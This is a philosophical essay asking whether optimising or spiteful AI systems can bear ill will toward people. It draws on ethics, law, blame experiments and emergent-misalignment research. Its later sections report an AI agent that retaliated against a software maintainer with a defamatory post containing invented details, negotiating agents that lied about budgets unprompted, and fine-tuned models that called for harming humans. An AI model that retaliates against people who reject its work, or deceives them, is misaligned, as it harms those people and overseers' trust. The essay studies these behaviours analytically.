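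Fischer and colleagues doubt that Quinn has avoided the problem. In one of their examples, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library and lies to Sam to get him out of the way. Sam drives off to a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills him. By Quinn's definition, Jack has caused the death through direct agency, although he intended only to send Sam on a wasted trip. Quinn could require that the harm come from exactly what served Jack's purpose. But the terror bomber's purpose was served by the civilians seeming dead, so their deaths would not count as direct agency either. To get both cases right, Quinn would have to say how closely the harm must be connected with what the agent intended.

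Quinn also distinguishes two kinds of direct agency, and this distinction survives the objection. Some agents exploit their victims, and so benefit from their presence. Others want to remove an obstacle that the victims present. The scores in the table show the difference when we compare how each machine would do with and without people in the world. Without people, the machine that uses bodies would make 99 billion paperclips instead of 100 billion, so it gains from their presence. The machine that disables people would make 100 billion instead of 98 billion, so it would be better off if they had never existed. The machine with the fumes would make 100 billion either way.

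Quinn suggested that exploiting people is harder to justify than eliminating them. But eliminating someone can still be a means rather than a side effect, as an example in McMahan's *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018) shows. A man running from a murderer can escape only across a narrow, wobbly bridge where a hiker is standing. He kills her as a means of getting past if he shakes the bridge to make her fall, but as a side effect if he just runs across, knowing that this will probably shake her off. McMahan thinks both are normally wrong when only one life is at stake.

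A machine that wants people out of the way resembles a hater only superficially. It seems much closer to hatred than a machine that only pollutes, because a hater also wants someone gone. Suppose, though, that engineers gave the third machine a casing that nobody could open, so that people could no longer switch it off. Disabling them would still mean making 2 billion fewer paperclips and would now gain it nothing, so it would leave them alone, whereas a hater would still want them gone.

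Using people's bodies does not involve hatred either. Quinn thought that such choices involve an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. Helen Frowe similarly argues that killing an innocent person by exploiting them shows that the exploiter regards them as a tool. McMahan replies that the main objection is to what the exploiter does, since someone could have this attitude and never act on it. Whichever of them is right, someone can treat a person as material without having a low opinion of them.

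An agent can even intend a harm and regret it. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life intends to remove the leg, but may be very sorry about the resulting disability. The paperclip maximiser has no regrets, but any harm it intends is, like the amputation, only a means to something else. An optimiser can therefore intend to harm people without hating them.

### Harm as an end

Things are different if an agent values harm for itself. A simple way to describe such an agent is

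U = m − a·h

where U is how good an outcome is for the agent, m is the agent's own gain, h is another person's welfare and a is the weight of its spite. If a is zero, the agent is indifferent to the other person. If a is positive, it has a spiteful preference, and a tells us how much of its own gain it will give up to reduce the other's welfare by one unit.

Suppose the agent can choose between an outcome with m = 6 and h = 4 and another with m = 5 and h = 1. The first is worth 6 − 4a and the second 5 − a, so the second is better when a is greater than 1/3. An agent with a = 1/2 will give up 1 unit of its own gain to make the other person 3 units worse off. An indifferent agent would choose the first outcome, because it gains more that way.

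The test for intention shows that such an agent aims at the harm. With a = 1/2, it values the first outcome at 4 and the second at 4.5, so it chooses the second. If the first option also reduced the other person's welfare to 1, it would be worth 5.5, and the agent would switch to it. The harm is therefore the reason for the agent's choice. It is also an end, because the other person's welfare counts directly in the agent's objective and not through any effect on the agent's own gain.

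A single attack is not enough to show spite, however, even if the attacker gives something up to carry it out. An agent might accept a loss to hurt a thief so that others won't steal from it. An experimenter could rule this out by making the choice secret and the encounter the last one, so that the harm couldn't deter anybody. A spiteful agent would still accept the loss to do harm.

### How training could produce spite

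The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches severe conflict involving AI systems, has considered where such preferences might come from. Its report *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. This differs slightly from wanting to reduce their welfare, because people sometimes want things that are bad for them. The report distinguishes between a general preference for frustrating others, vengefulness towards those who seem to have done wrong, and spite towards a particular group. In the formula, *a* would be positive for everyone in the first case, only for supposed wrongdoers in the second, and only for members of the group in the third.

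Training might favour spite because rivals concede more to a spiteful agent. Suppose a rival proposes how to divide 10 units between itself and an agent. If the agent refuses, they fight and each ends up with 1. An agent that cares only about its own gain will accept anything above 1, so the rival can keep almost 9. If a = 1/2, so that the agent counts each unit the rival gets as a loss of half a unit, it would rather fight than let the rival keep more than about 6.3. A rival that knows this has to leave the agent about 3.7. Training that rewards the agent only for what it obtains could therefore make it spiteful. But this works only if others can tell what the agent's preferences are, as the report acknowledges.

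Spite can also help an agent win. Suppose developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a tournament. An agent with 6 points would lose to a rival with 7, but by giving up 1 point to reduce the rival's score by 3, it wins by 5 to 4. An agent that simply liked to see others do badly would do well in many such tournaments, and it might keep this preference even when there was nothing to win.

A system could also learn spite from people. Someone who trains a system by example may retaliate even when it does them no good, and the system may copy the motive as well as the behaviour. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes a review of research on revenge that found people punish others in economic games even when they know they won't meet them again. When deciding how severe a punishment should be, people also care more about whether it matches the offence than whether it will prevent another one.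 An unconditional wish to harm everyone is rare, but revenge and hostility to outsiders are common, so a system that learned spite from people would be more likely to acquire one of these narrower forms.

Finally, a useful habit might generalise badly. Agents in training might all cooperate because each threatens to punish the first betrayal for ever. Since nobody betrays anyone, no agent carries out its threat, and training never penalises the threat for being too harsh. After training, an agent might respond to a small or accidental offence with enormous and pointless harm.

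These arguments are theoretical, and the report presents no experiment in which a system became spiteful in any of these ways. They are still more plausible than the idea that a machine would come to hate people simply by becoming intelligent, because each identifies something in training that would reward or preserve a spiteful preference. Some of the remedies would also take little effort. Developers could score agents on how well they do rather than on whether they beat others, replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and remove pointless retaliation from training examples. But developers may sometimes want an agent to punish cheating, and it isn't easy to tell justified punishment from spite. Rivals might also exploit an agent they know to be free of spite, although according to the report this effect is likely to be small.

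The Center on Long-Term Risk worries about spite partly because it makes fights between agents more likely. A war that destroys resources on both sides is less bad by a spiteful agent's standards, since the agent counts the other side's losses as gains.

### Whether spite amounts to hatred

A machine with a spiteful preference is much closer to hatred than a paperclip maximiser is. We can see what it still lacks by comparing it with AM, a military computer in a 1967 short story by Harlan Ellison. AM becomes conscious, kills nearly all of humanity in a nuclear war and keeps five survivors alive underground to torture them.

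AM plainly desires harm for its own sake. It gains nothing from starving the five survivors, and it prevents them from killing themselves so that it can keep harming them. The spiteful agent also desires harm for its own sake, since it gives negative weight to another's welfare. But that weight must be a real desire, not merely a formula that fits a few of the agent's choices. If someone blocked one way of doing the harm, the agent would have to look for another.

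Whether the agent has a target depends on whose welfare h stands for and whether the agent represents them. Spite towards a group has a target, just as hatred of a kind of person does. But an agent that had only learned to lower a number on another player's scoreboard might not represent that player at all. AM hates humanity as a whole and also knows its five victims individually. It has given one of them, formerly a brilliant scientist, the body of an ape.

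A spiteful agent stays spiteful as long as its objective gives the same weight to harming others. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", the computer AM is still tormenting its victims more than a century after the war. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects preferences to last longer than other features of an agent, because agents generally try to preserve them. But if a system took on a new objective with every task, its spite might last no longer than a driver's rage.

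The formula doesn't require feeling, whereas AM is full of rage. If feeling is a normal but not a necessary part of hatred, this difference doesn't rule out hatred in the spiteful agent.

Like the combat drone, the spiteful agent lacks a negative evaluation of its target. AM, by contrast, blames human beings for giving it enormous powers while leaving it trapped and unable to use them freely, and it thinks they deserve what it does to them. The spiteful agent's formula represents another person's welfare as bad, but not the person. Regarding a woman as bad involves more than giving her welfare negative weight, though someone might object that the two are the same. A hater's opinion of her also influences what he notices about her, how he explains her actions and what he is ready to believe about her. An agent could accept a loss to make her worse off while being accurate and even-handed in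 all these respects.

A vengeful agent comes closer to hatred, since it must at least judge that someone has done wrong. But that judgement is about what the target did, which is more typical of anger. To hate the target, the agent would have to conclude that the target was bad and want the harm for that reason.

This missing condition would make little difference to the victims. Suppose AM felt no rage and had no opinion of the five survivors, but gave their welfare a large negative weight. It would not hate them, but it could keep them alive and torture them exactly as it does in the story.

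## Whether indifference is a form of ill will

A machine that kills people to make paperclips may bear them ill will even if it doesn't hate them. People often condemn one another for indifference. A landlord who lets a family freeze to save the price of a new boiler may have nothing against them, but hardly anyone would think better of him for saying so. If a machine can be indifferent in the way the landlord is, Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves us rules out hatred but not a serious moral fault.

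### Resentment and the will behind an injury

The philosopher P. F. Strawson developed this idea in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", which starts from how much people care about others' attitudes and intentions towards them. In a passage that Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* quotes, Strawson imagines someone treading on his hand. It may hurt just as much if the person did it accidentally while trying to help him as if they did it "in contemptuous disregard for my existence" or from a wish to injure him. But he would resent the disregard or the malice in a way that he wouldn't resent the accident.

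Strawson called responses such as resentment and gratitude reactive attitudes. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, describes them as responses to the good, ill or indifferent will that people show towards each other and themselves. Strawson's example mixes indifference with contempt, which involves a low opinion of someone, but resentment doesn't seem to require contempt. Suppose a man steps on someone's hand because it lies on the shortest way to the bar, just as he would have stepped on a plank. He has no opinion of the hand's owner, but the owner will still resent what he did.

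In ordinary speech, "ill will" often means wanting someone to do badly, and an indifferent agent has none. In a broader sense, ill will is any morally objectionable orientation towards others, which can include failing to care about them. The broader sense is more useful for deciding whether "it doesn't hate you" is an excuse, because people resent disregard as well as malice. But adopting it doesn't settle the dispute about machines, because someone still has to show that a machine's indifference is a moral fault and not a morally neutral property like the hardness of a stone.

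### Travis and Tesber

Altehenger and colleagues argue that indifference can be a fault by comparing a profit-driven taxi, which they call Tesber, with its human twin, Travis. Travis has learned that obeying the traffic rules usually pays, except when nobody is watching. He comes to a man in the lane whom he can't drive round, and stopping would take too long. His passengers are too deep in conversation to notice, so he runs the man over.

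Travis doesn't hate the man. He would have preferred an empty lane, and he gains nothing from the man's injuries. But he is ruthless and selfish, and having nothing against his victim would be no defence. Tesber has the same goal and information, and does the same thing. If Travis is to blame because he is indifferent to everything except profit, it is hard to see why Tesber isn't to blame too.

Altehenger and colleagues use "blame" in a limited sense, which philosophers call attributability. In their example, Abegail steps on your foot because someone pushed her, while Babila does it because she wants to hurt you. It is fitting to think Babila cruel and to disapprove of what she did because her action, unlike Abegail's, expresses something about her. Blame of this kind doesn't have to include anger or resentment, and it doesn't imply that the agent deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation.

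Their argument relies on a theory of blame from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, which supplies the first premise.

1. An agent is to blame for an action if the action is explained by its desire for something bad for its own sake, or by its lack of such a desire for something good.
2. Tesber is an agent with desires.
3. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people.
4. Tesber runs the man over because it lacks this desire.
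5. So Tesber is to blame for running him over.

The second premise depends on what a desire is, but Tesber has desires according to most leading theories. The third premise follows from the description of the case, in which Tesber wants only profit on the road.

The fourth premise needs more defence, because countless missing things would have changed what happened if they had been present. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of crops that fail. The crops would have survived if the rains had come, and also if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on earth, but only the missing rain explains why they failed, because the rains could easily have come. Tesber would have stopped if it had had a desire to avoid killing people, and Altehenger and colleagues think it could easily have had one, because a programmer could have given it that desire or it could have acquired it through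 learning.

The first premise is the most controversial, as Altehenger and colleagues acknowledge. Its main attraction is that it explains what is wrong with Travis without assuming he has a grudge. Altehenger and colleagues describe Tesber as lacking good will, and say that a machine such as the combat drone, which wants people dead, shows ill will. Both machines show ill will in the broader sense of the term.

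### Stones, toddlers and psychopaths

On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, a lack of good desires is grounds for blame only if it explains an action by making sense of it in light of what the agent wants. Tesber drives on because this serves its desire for profit and it has no desire that counts against doing so. A stone that rolls down a hill and kills a man also lacks any desire to avoid killing him, but its rolling can't be explained by what it wants, so the stone is not a counterexample to the theory.

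A landmine is a harder case than a stone, because its makers could easily have fitted a switch that turned it off when the war ended. Its absence may well explain why the mine killed a farmer thirty years later. The missing switch may show a lack of concern in the people who designed the mine, but not in the mine itself, which doesn't want anything any more than the stone does.

Dogs and toddlers have desires but lack many good ones, so the theory might seem to make them blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues reply that dogs and toddlers, unlike a taxi, could not easily have had a desire as sophisticated as the desire to avoid killing people, because their biology rules this out. They add that even if the theory did make dogs and toddlers blameworthy, this would be less troubling than it sounds, since blame in the attributability sense doesn't license punishment.

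The reply about biology has an odd consequence for machines. Suppose two taxis run people over for profit. An engineer could have changed one taxi's objective in five minutes, but the other's is permanently etched into a chip that can't hold another. By the reasoning that excuses toddlers, only the adjustable taxi is to blame, although both taxis make their decisions in the same way. How ruthless an agent is shouldn't depend on how easily someone could have made it kinder.

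Psychopaths raise the same difficulty. Some readers may think that Travis is a psychopath and so can't be to blame. Altehenger and colleagues answer that several prominent philosophers, including Gary Watson and David Shoemaker, have argued that psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. But some psychopaths may have a biology that means they could not easily have cared about others. If biology excuses the toddler, it should excuse them too.

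More plausibly, a toddler is excused because he doesn't understand what he is doing to other people, whereas a psychopath may understand perfectly well that his victim will die. This suggests a different objection to blaming Tesber, that a taxi can't be indifferent to right and wrong if it doesn't understand what they are.

On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, a good agent needs to want things that are in fact right or good, such as telling the truth, relieving suffering or not killing people, but it doesn't need to think about rightness as such. So Tesber could be indifferent without having the concept of wrongness, but it would need some grasp that a man was about to die. In the story, Tesber detects a man. A real taxi's software might register only an obstacle of a certain size and the likely cost of repairing the bumper. Like a driver who mistook the man for a bag of rubbish, that taxi wouldn't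 be indifferent to him in the sense that matters for blame.

Another objection is that Travis literally doesn't care about the man, while Tesber doesn't care only in a metaphorical sense. Altehenger and colleagues reply that to care about something is to desire it for its own sake, so anything that lacks the desire literally doesn't care. Other philosophers identify caring with a disposition to have certain emotions, or connect it with judgements about what matters, but on those theories, too, Tesber literally doesn't care about the man. The same is true of the stone, so the real disagreement is about when a failure to care is a fault.

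Two other philosophers, Hakli and Mäkelä, object that robots can't be responsible because engineers gave them their goals, much as a manipulator might implant goals in a person. Altehenger and colleagues answer that Travis would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so, though this history might make it unfair to punish him. This is a good answer if blame means only a negative judgement of the agent, but a much weaker one if blame means punishment.

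### Whether the machine has a will to judge

Smith and Vickers (2021) take a stricter view in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, concluding that no present-day AI is morally responsible for anything. They follow Strawson in distinguishing excuses from exemptions. A woman who is pushed down the stairs and knocks someone over has an excuse, because the collision doesn't reflect her will. Small children and animals are exempt because they lack the kind of will that could be good or bad in the relevant way.

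Smith and Vickers say that a full member of the moral community must be able to have reactive attitudes, to recognise other people's as demands for better treatment, and to respond to them. They call a system "weak AI" if it imitates human behaviour but has no will, and they include even fully self-driving cars. A "strong AI", which would have an inner life and behave just like a normal agent, might be responsible if it also had the right emotional capacities.

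Smith and Vickers disagree with Altehenger and colleagues partly because they mean different things by responsibility. Smith and Vickers are asking whether it is appropriate to resent someone, a question Altehenger and colleagues leave aside. Their views still conflict, because if a self-driving car has no will that could be good or bad, Tesber's behaviour can't express a lack of good will, and nobody should call it ruthless.

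A related argument is that to resent someone is to protest against their failure to take one's interests into account, so resentment is fitting only towards something that can take them into account. Being angry with an AI system would then be as much a mistake as being angry with a phone. The argument is convincing for a phone, but Tesber already weighs delay, profit and the risk that somebody will find out, and its makers could add a number for the man's safety. Tesber can therefore take his interests into account if that only means weighing them in this way. It probably can't if that means understanding why his life matters, but then Travis might not be able to either.

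Lack of consciousness may not settle the matter. Antill (2024) argues in *Robots and reactive attitudes* that sophisticated AI systems could be appropriate objects of reactive attitudes such as love even if they were not conscious. This doesn't show that resentment would also be appropriate, since it is appropriate to love a newborn baby but not to resent one.

The most defensible view is that indifference is a form of ill will, in the broader sense, when an agent understands that its action will harm someone and gives this no weight in deciding what to do. Travis clearly meets this condition. Tesber meets it if it really does want profit and understand that the man will die, as the story invites us to suppose. A paperclip maximiser that knows what its factories will do to people also meets it. Resenting such a machine is harder to justify than disapproving of it, because resentment is partly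 a demand for better treatment, and the machine may be unable to recognise that demand.

### Whether people see guilt in machines

Experiments suggest that most people don't find the idea of a blameworthy taxi as strange as some critics will assume. These critics will object that any theory implying one is too counterintuitive to be true.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) analysed answers from 513 Americans, each of whom had read one of twelve versions of a story. In every version, Jarvis, the manager of some potato fields, used a new fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot with AI that could make its own decisions. Jarvis knew about the pollution in half the versions of each kind. The outcome also varied. A dry season in half the versions made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, while in the others heavy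 rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill. Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

Participants judged the action wrong if Jarvis knew it would pollute the water but not otherwise, and it made almost no difference whether he was a man, a company or a robot. They also ascribed knowledge and desire to the robot about as readily as to the others. But even when Jarvis knew, the average rating for wanting to pollute the water stayed below the midpoint of the scale. Participants condemned Jarvis for knowingly going ahead even though they didn't think he wanted the damage, which fits Strawson's view that people object to disregard as well as to malice.

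Stuart and Kneer also tested whether participants were speaking metaphorically about the robot. They offered four descriptions: that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" (in quotation marks), that he had information, and that he was aware. Participants speaking metaphorically should have preferred the quotation marks or the weaker wording for the robot. But those who read about the robot showed no more preference for these than those who read about the man or the company. This is good evidence that they meant it literally, although they may have been imagining a robot far more advanced than any that existed.

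When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the man or the company. If the robot knew about the pollution, they also blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible, but they leave the explanation open.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studies a case more like a misspecified objective, in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated blame from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78.4 and the user 45. Carro and Lagnado then varied who chose the goal and who chose the hacking, and 52 to 56 people read each version.

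| Version | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chooses the goal, AI chooses the hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chooses the goal and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when the AI itself had chosen to hack. In those cases, they blamed it about as much for pursuing an innocent goal it had been given as for pursuing a goal it had chosen, which was to get money in order to gain power over society. Carro and Lagnado didn't ask about ill will, so participants may have blamed the AI for choosing a criminal method without forming any view of its attitude to the victims.

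Other results are mixed, even for self-driving cars. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which one group of experimenters found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both it and the human had made mistakes. Another group found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. People clearly can blame machines, but how much they do depends on the scenario. Stuart and Kneer point out that none of these findings show that people are right to blame machines.

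### Malice without hatred

Judges and legislators had to decide how serious indifference is long before there were self-driving taxis. In everyday English, malice suggests spite, but in homicide law "malice aforethought" is a technical term for the state of mind that makes an unlawful killing murder. In California, as Justice Kennard explains in *People v. Lasko*, malice is express if the killer intends to kill, and implied if the killer doesn't intend to but knows that the conduct endangers someone's life and acts with conscious disregard for life.

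The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 520. First or Second Degree Murder With Malice Aforethought* is a standard instruction that judges read to juries. In the version that preceded a revision in September 2025, it explains that malice "does not require hatred or ill will toward the victim". Jurors can find implied malice if four things are true:

- the defendant acted intentionally;
- the natural and probable consequences of the act were dangerous to human life;
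- the defendant knew this at the time;
- the defendant deliberately went ahead with conscious disregard for life.

Travis meets all four conditions, so on these facts a jury could convict him of murder even if it accepted that he had not meant the man to die. A killer can therefore have malice in law while feeling nothing about his victim. A man who kills his brother in a sudden, furious quarrel, however, may lack malice even if he wanted his brother dead. Kennard writes that someone who intentionally kills in the heat of passion lacks malice and is guilty only of voluntary manslaughter.

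Other rules in American homicide law mention indifference by name. Under California's felony-murder rule, someone who takes part in a crime such as a robbery can be guilty of murder even if an accomplice did the killing. One way to establish this is to show that the person was a major participant and acted with "reckless indifference to human life" (Judicial Council of California, 2019). The Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures, also classes a reckless killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to the value of human life.

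These rules support the view that indifference can be as serious a fault as wanting someone dead, but they don't show that it is the same fault. The jury instruction distinguishes malice from ill will, so it evidently uses "ill will" in the narrow sense. Lawyers also define these terms to decide whom to punish and how severely, which isn't a question about Tesber.

The knowledge requirement for implied malice carries over to machines, at least by analogy. Nobody can consciously disregard a danger without being aware of it, so a taxi that registered only an obstacle would not meet the test for implied malice. For the same reason, it would not be indifferent in the morally relevant sense.

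### Legal intent without a guilty machine

If liability depends on someone's state of mind, a company might escape it by replacing an employee with a program. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) hold that present AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do, and they propose two ways to close this loophole. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could ignore its state of mind and judge its behaviour by an objective standard, such as whether the people who designed and used it took reasonable care. Either way, the people and companies behind the program would be responsible.

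Ayres and Balkin argue that the usual reasons for examining a defendant's actual state of mind don't apply to programs. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that the speaker understood that the messages would cause fear. Justice Elena Kagan explained that without this requirement, people might avoid even lawful speech. A program has no political liberty to protect and no fear of lawsuits that would keep it quiet.

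Defamation shows how their proposal would work. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", another technical term, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It doesn't require hatred. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a politician's crimes and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for malice in the model. They would treat it like a defective product and ask whether its designers had taken reasonable steps to prevent such answers. But a person who wrote a prompt in order to get defamatory material about the politician, true or not, and then published it does have a state of mind to examine.

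Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that courts can attribute intent to an AI system's conduct for specific legal purposes without deciding whether the system has a mind. They argue that lawyers have always used intent to allocate responsibility. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, for instance, a court enforced a contract to sell a farm even though the seller insisted he had been joking, because his words and behaviour had reasonably suggested that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds of their own.

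Gervais and Nay list five factors that should make a court readier to treat a system's conduct as intentional:

- the system chooses its own means or starts things on its own initiative;
- it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- its makers designed it to make people rely on it;
- nobody can explain how it reached its decision;
- someone has deployed it where mistakes are especially dangerous, such as in healthcare or among children.

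Two experiments tested the first two factors. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a working server while the experimenters introduced faults such as missing files and permission errors. It often changed its method, but it never replaced the goal with an easier one. In the other experiment, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They regularly misrepresented their position, for example by inventing budget limits, although nobody had told them to deceive. These results are good evidence that agents can pursue an assigned goal flexibly, but they are not evidence of ill will, since a negotiator can lie about a budget without wishing the other side harm.

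Gervais and Nay do not want courts to convict machines, because they see no point in ascribing a guilty mind to a system that nobody can punish, deter or shame. They would rather prosecute people who recklessly deploy dangerous systems. A system's conduct might therefore count as intentional in a lawsuit over an injury but not in a criminal trial. Ayres and Balkin also allow courts to ascribe intentions to programs. The main difference is that they start from the claim that AI lacks intentions, while Gervais and Nay think courts need not decide whether it has them.

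Some of Gervais and Nay's factors have little to do with what a system is trying to do. A court might be more willing to treat a taxi's behaviour as intentional because nobody could explain the behaviour or because the taxi worked near a school. That may be a sensible way to make sure victims receive compensation, but neither fact would be evidence of the taxi's attitude to pedestrians. Under either proposal, the family of the man in the lane could sue the company that put Tesber on the road, and the court would not have to decide whether Tesber bore him any ill will.

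## Language models that express hatred

A paperclip maximiser is indifferent to people because its objective leaves them out, but language models learn from human writing, which contains a lot of hatred. To predict that writing, a model almost has to learn something about how hateful people talk and act. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives the simpler example of an angry customer, who writes a different message from a satisfied one. A model can better predict the next line of a customer's message if it can tell which kind of customer is writing.

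Developers then train the model to write as one character, usually a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, and Anthropic thinks the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that models have also learned how people deceive each other and take power, and that later safety training may suppress such behaviour only superficially.

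A language model can therefore represent hatred and write hateful things, and if it can publish web pages or send emails, it can also act as a hateful person would. But a novelist can describe a bigot's hatred in detail without sharing it. Whether a model that expresses hatred is more like the bigot or the novelist depends on what produces the words.

### An agent that attacked a maintainer

Matplotlib is a free software library for drawing graphs, with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers accept new code only if a human who understands the changes is involved. In February 2026, one maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people give a language model a personality and leave it to work on the internet by itself.

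The agent responded by publishing an attack on Shambaugh. According to his *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the agent searched his past work and personal information for evidence of hypocrisy. It then wrote that he had rejected the code out of prejudice and insecurity, to protect "his little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it advised readers to fight back against such discrimination. The agent later apologised and continued offering code to other projects.

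Shambaugh's *Forensics and More Fallout* (2026) examines whether a person was behind the attack. The agent's public record shows activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. Nobody could have done all of that by hand, although someone could have stepped in for an hour or two.

The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's next post, *The Operator Came Forward*, the operator had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent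 chance that a human pretended to be an AI. Nobody else has been able to check the operator's story.

If the story is true, the most likely cause is a file in plain English that described the agent's personality. The file referred to the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI bully it, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to be malicious. The file also included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. It is also unclear which language model wrote the attack, because the operator switched between models from several companies.

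Gizmodo described the post as an imitation of someone outraged. That fits the file, since a proud and combative character might well write such a post after having work rejected, and the internet has plenty of examples to learn from. The post also has two of the marks of hatred, because it is about a particular man and treats the rejection as a sign of what he is like. But the agent seems to have been trying to get its code accepted, or at least to win the argument. Unlike Pam, who hated her landlord and would not have let the matter go, the agent apologised, carried out no further attacks and moved on to other people's software.

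### Hostility after training on bad code

Training that seems unrelated to hostility can also produce hostile output. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, by training it further on a small set of examples, each showing an assistant supplying computer code with a security flaw. The model then gave vicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

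*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect disappeared when the same sort of flawed code came with an educational purpose, so the flaws themselves can't have made the model hostile. A teacher does nothing wrong by supplying a flawed program that a class needs, but an assistant who slips the same flaw into a stranger's program is either careless or malicious. One explanation is that the training taught the model to write like someone who would do that to a stranger.

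Domingues and colleagues tested how far such hostility is directed at humans. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of thirteen datasets that were supposed to cause the effect, then separately measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including anti-human sentiment. They used about 400 test items for each kind and left out any on the subject of the training. Two other language models scored each reply from 0 (worst) to 100, and a score below 30 counted as bad behaviour.

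The researchers calculated how much of the remaining room for bad behaviour each model had used up:

shift = (r₂ − r₁) / (1 − r₁)

where r₁ is the rate of bad replies before fine-tuning and r₂ is the rate afterwards. For example, a model that went from 10 per cent to 55 per cent would have a shift of 0.45 / 0.9, or 0.5. The table gives average shifts over the datasets.

| Model | Anti-human sentiment | Deception |
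|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Anti-human sentiment rose in seven of the eight models when the researchers trained them on bad answers, but it hardly changed when they trained models on good answers to the same questions, so the bad answers were responsible. Deception rose more than anti-human sentiment in every model, although the deception figures are harder to interpret because the models already deceived often, which left less room for an increase. The training seems to have made most of the models worse in many ways, of which hostility to humans was only one. The eighth model may be an exception only because the fine-tuning method altered less of its network.

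Training on insecure code had a surprisingly weak effect in this study. When Domingues and colleagues asked the eight questions that most earlier researchers had used, the models trained on insecure code gave bad answers at an average rate of 0.00, though they became more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18. Insecure code can evidently make a model more discriminatory without making it call for the end of humanity, and the dramatic replies from GPT-4o are not typical of such training.

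### Villains in the training data

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looks for the source of the hostility inside models, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into thousands of features, each of which tends to appear with a particular kind of content. One feature pushed the original model towards misalignment more effectively than any other. It responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's training data, and it also responded to prompts that try to give the assistant a new personality. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" and concluded that it represents a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

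In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open models. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the replies were misaligned. After training on good advice, the rate was at most 0.42 per cent.

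The researchers then tried steering, which means adding a feature's pattern to a network's activity, or subtracting it, as the network replies. Adding a single feature to Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of its replies misaligned, even though its fine-tuning had included no harmful advice. Subtracting features from some of the misaligned models reduced their rates to about 1 per cent. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that the selected features help cause the misaligned behaviour.

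To find out where such features come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated the features. Many of the top pages were about fictional villains, domination or abuse, and they often came from fan sites and opinion blogs. But training on these pages did not reliably make a model misaligned. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.58 per cent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Training on new questions and answers that another language model based on the pages produced rates of up to 10.83 per cent, with far less incoherence. The researchers suggest, but haven't established, that fine-tuning gives the assistant a character that the model had already learned.

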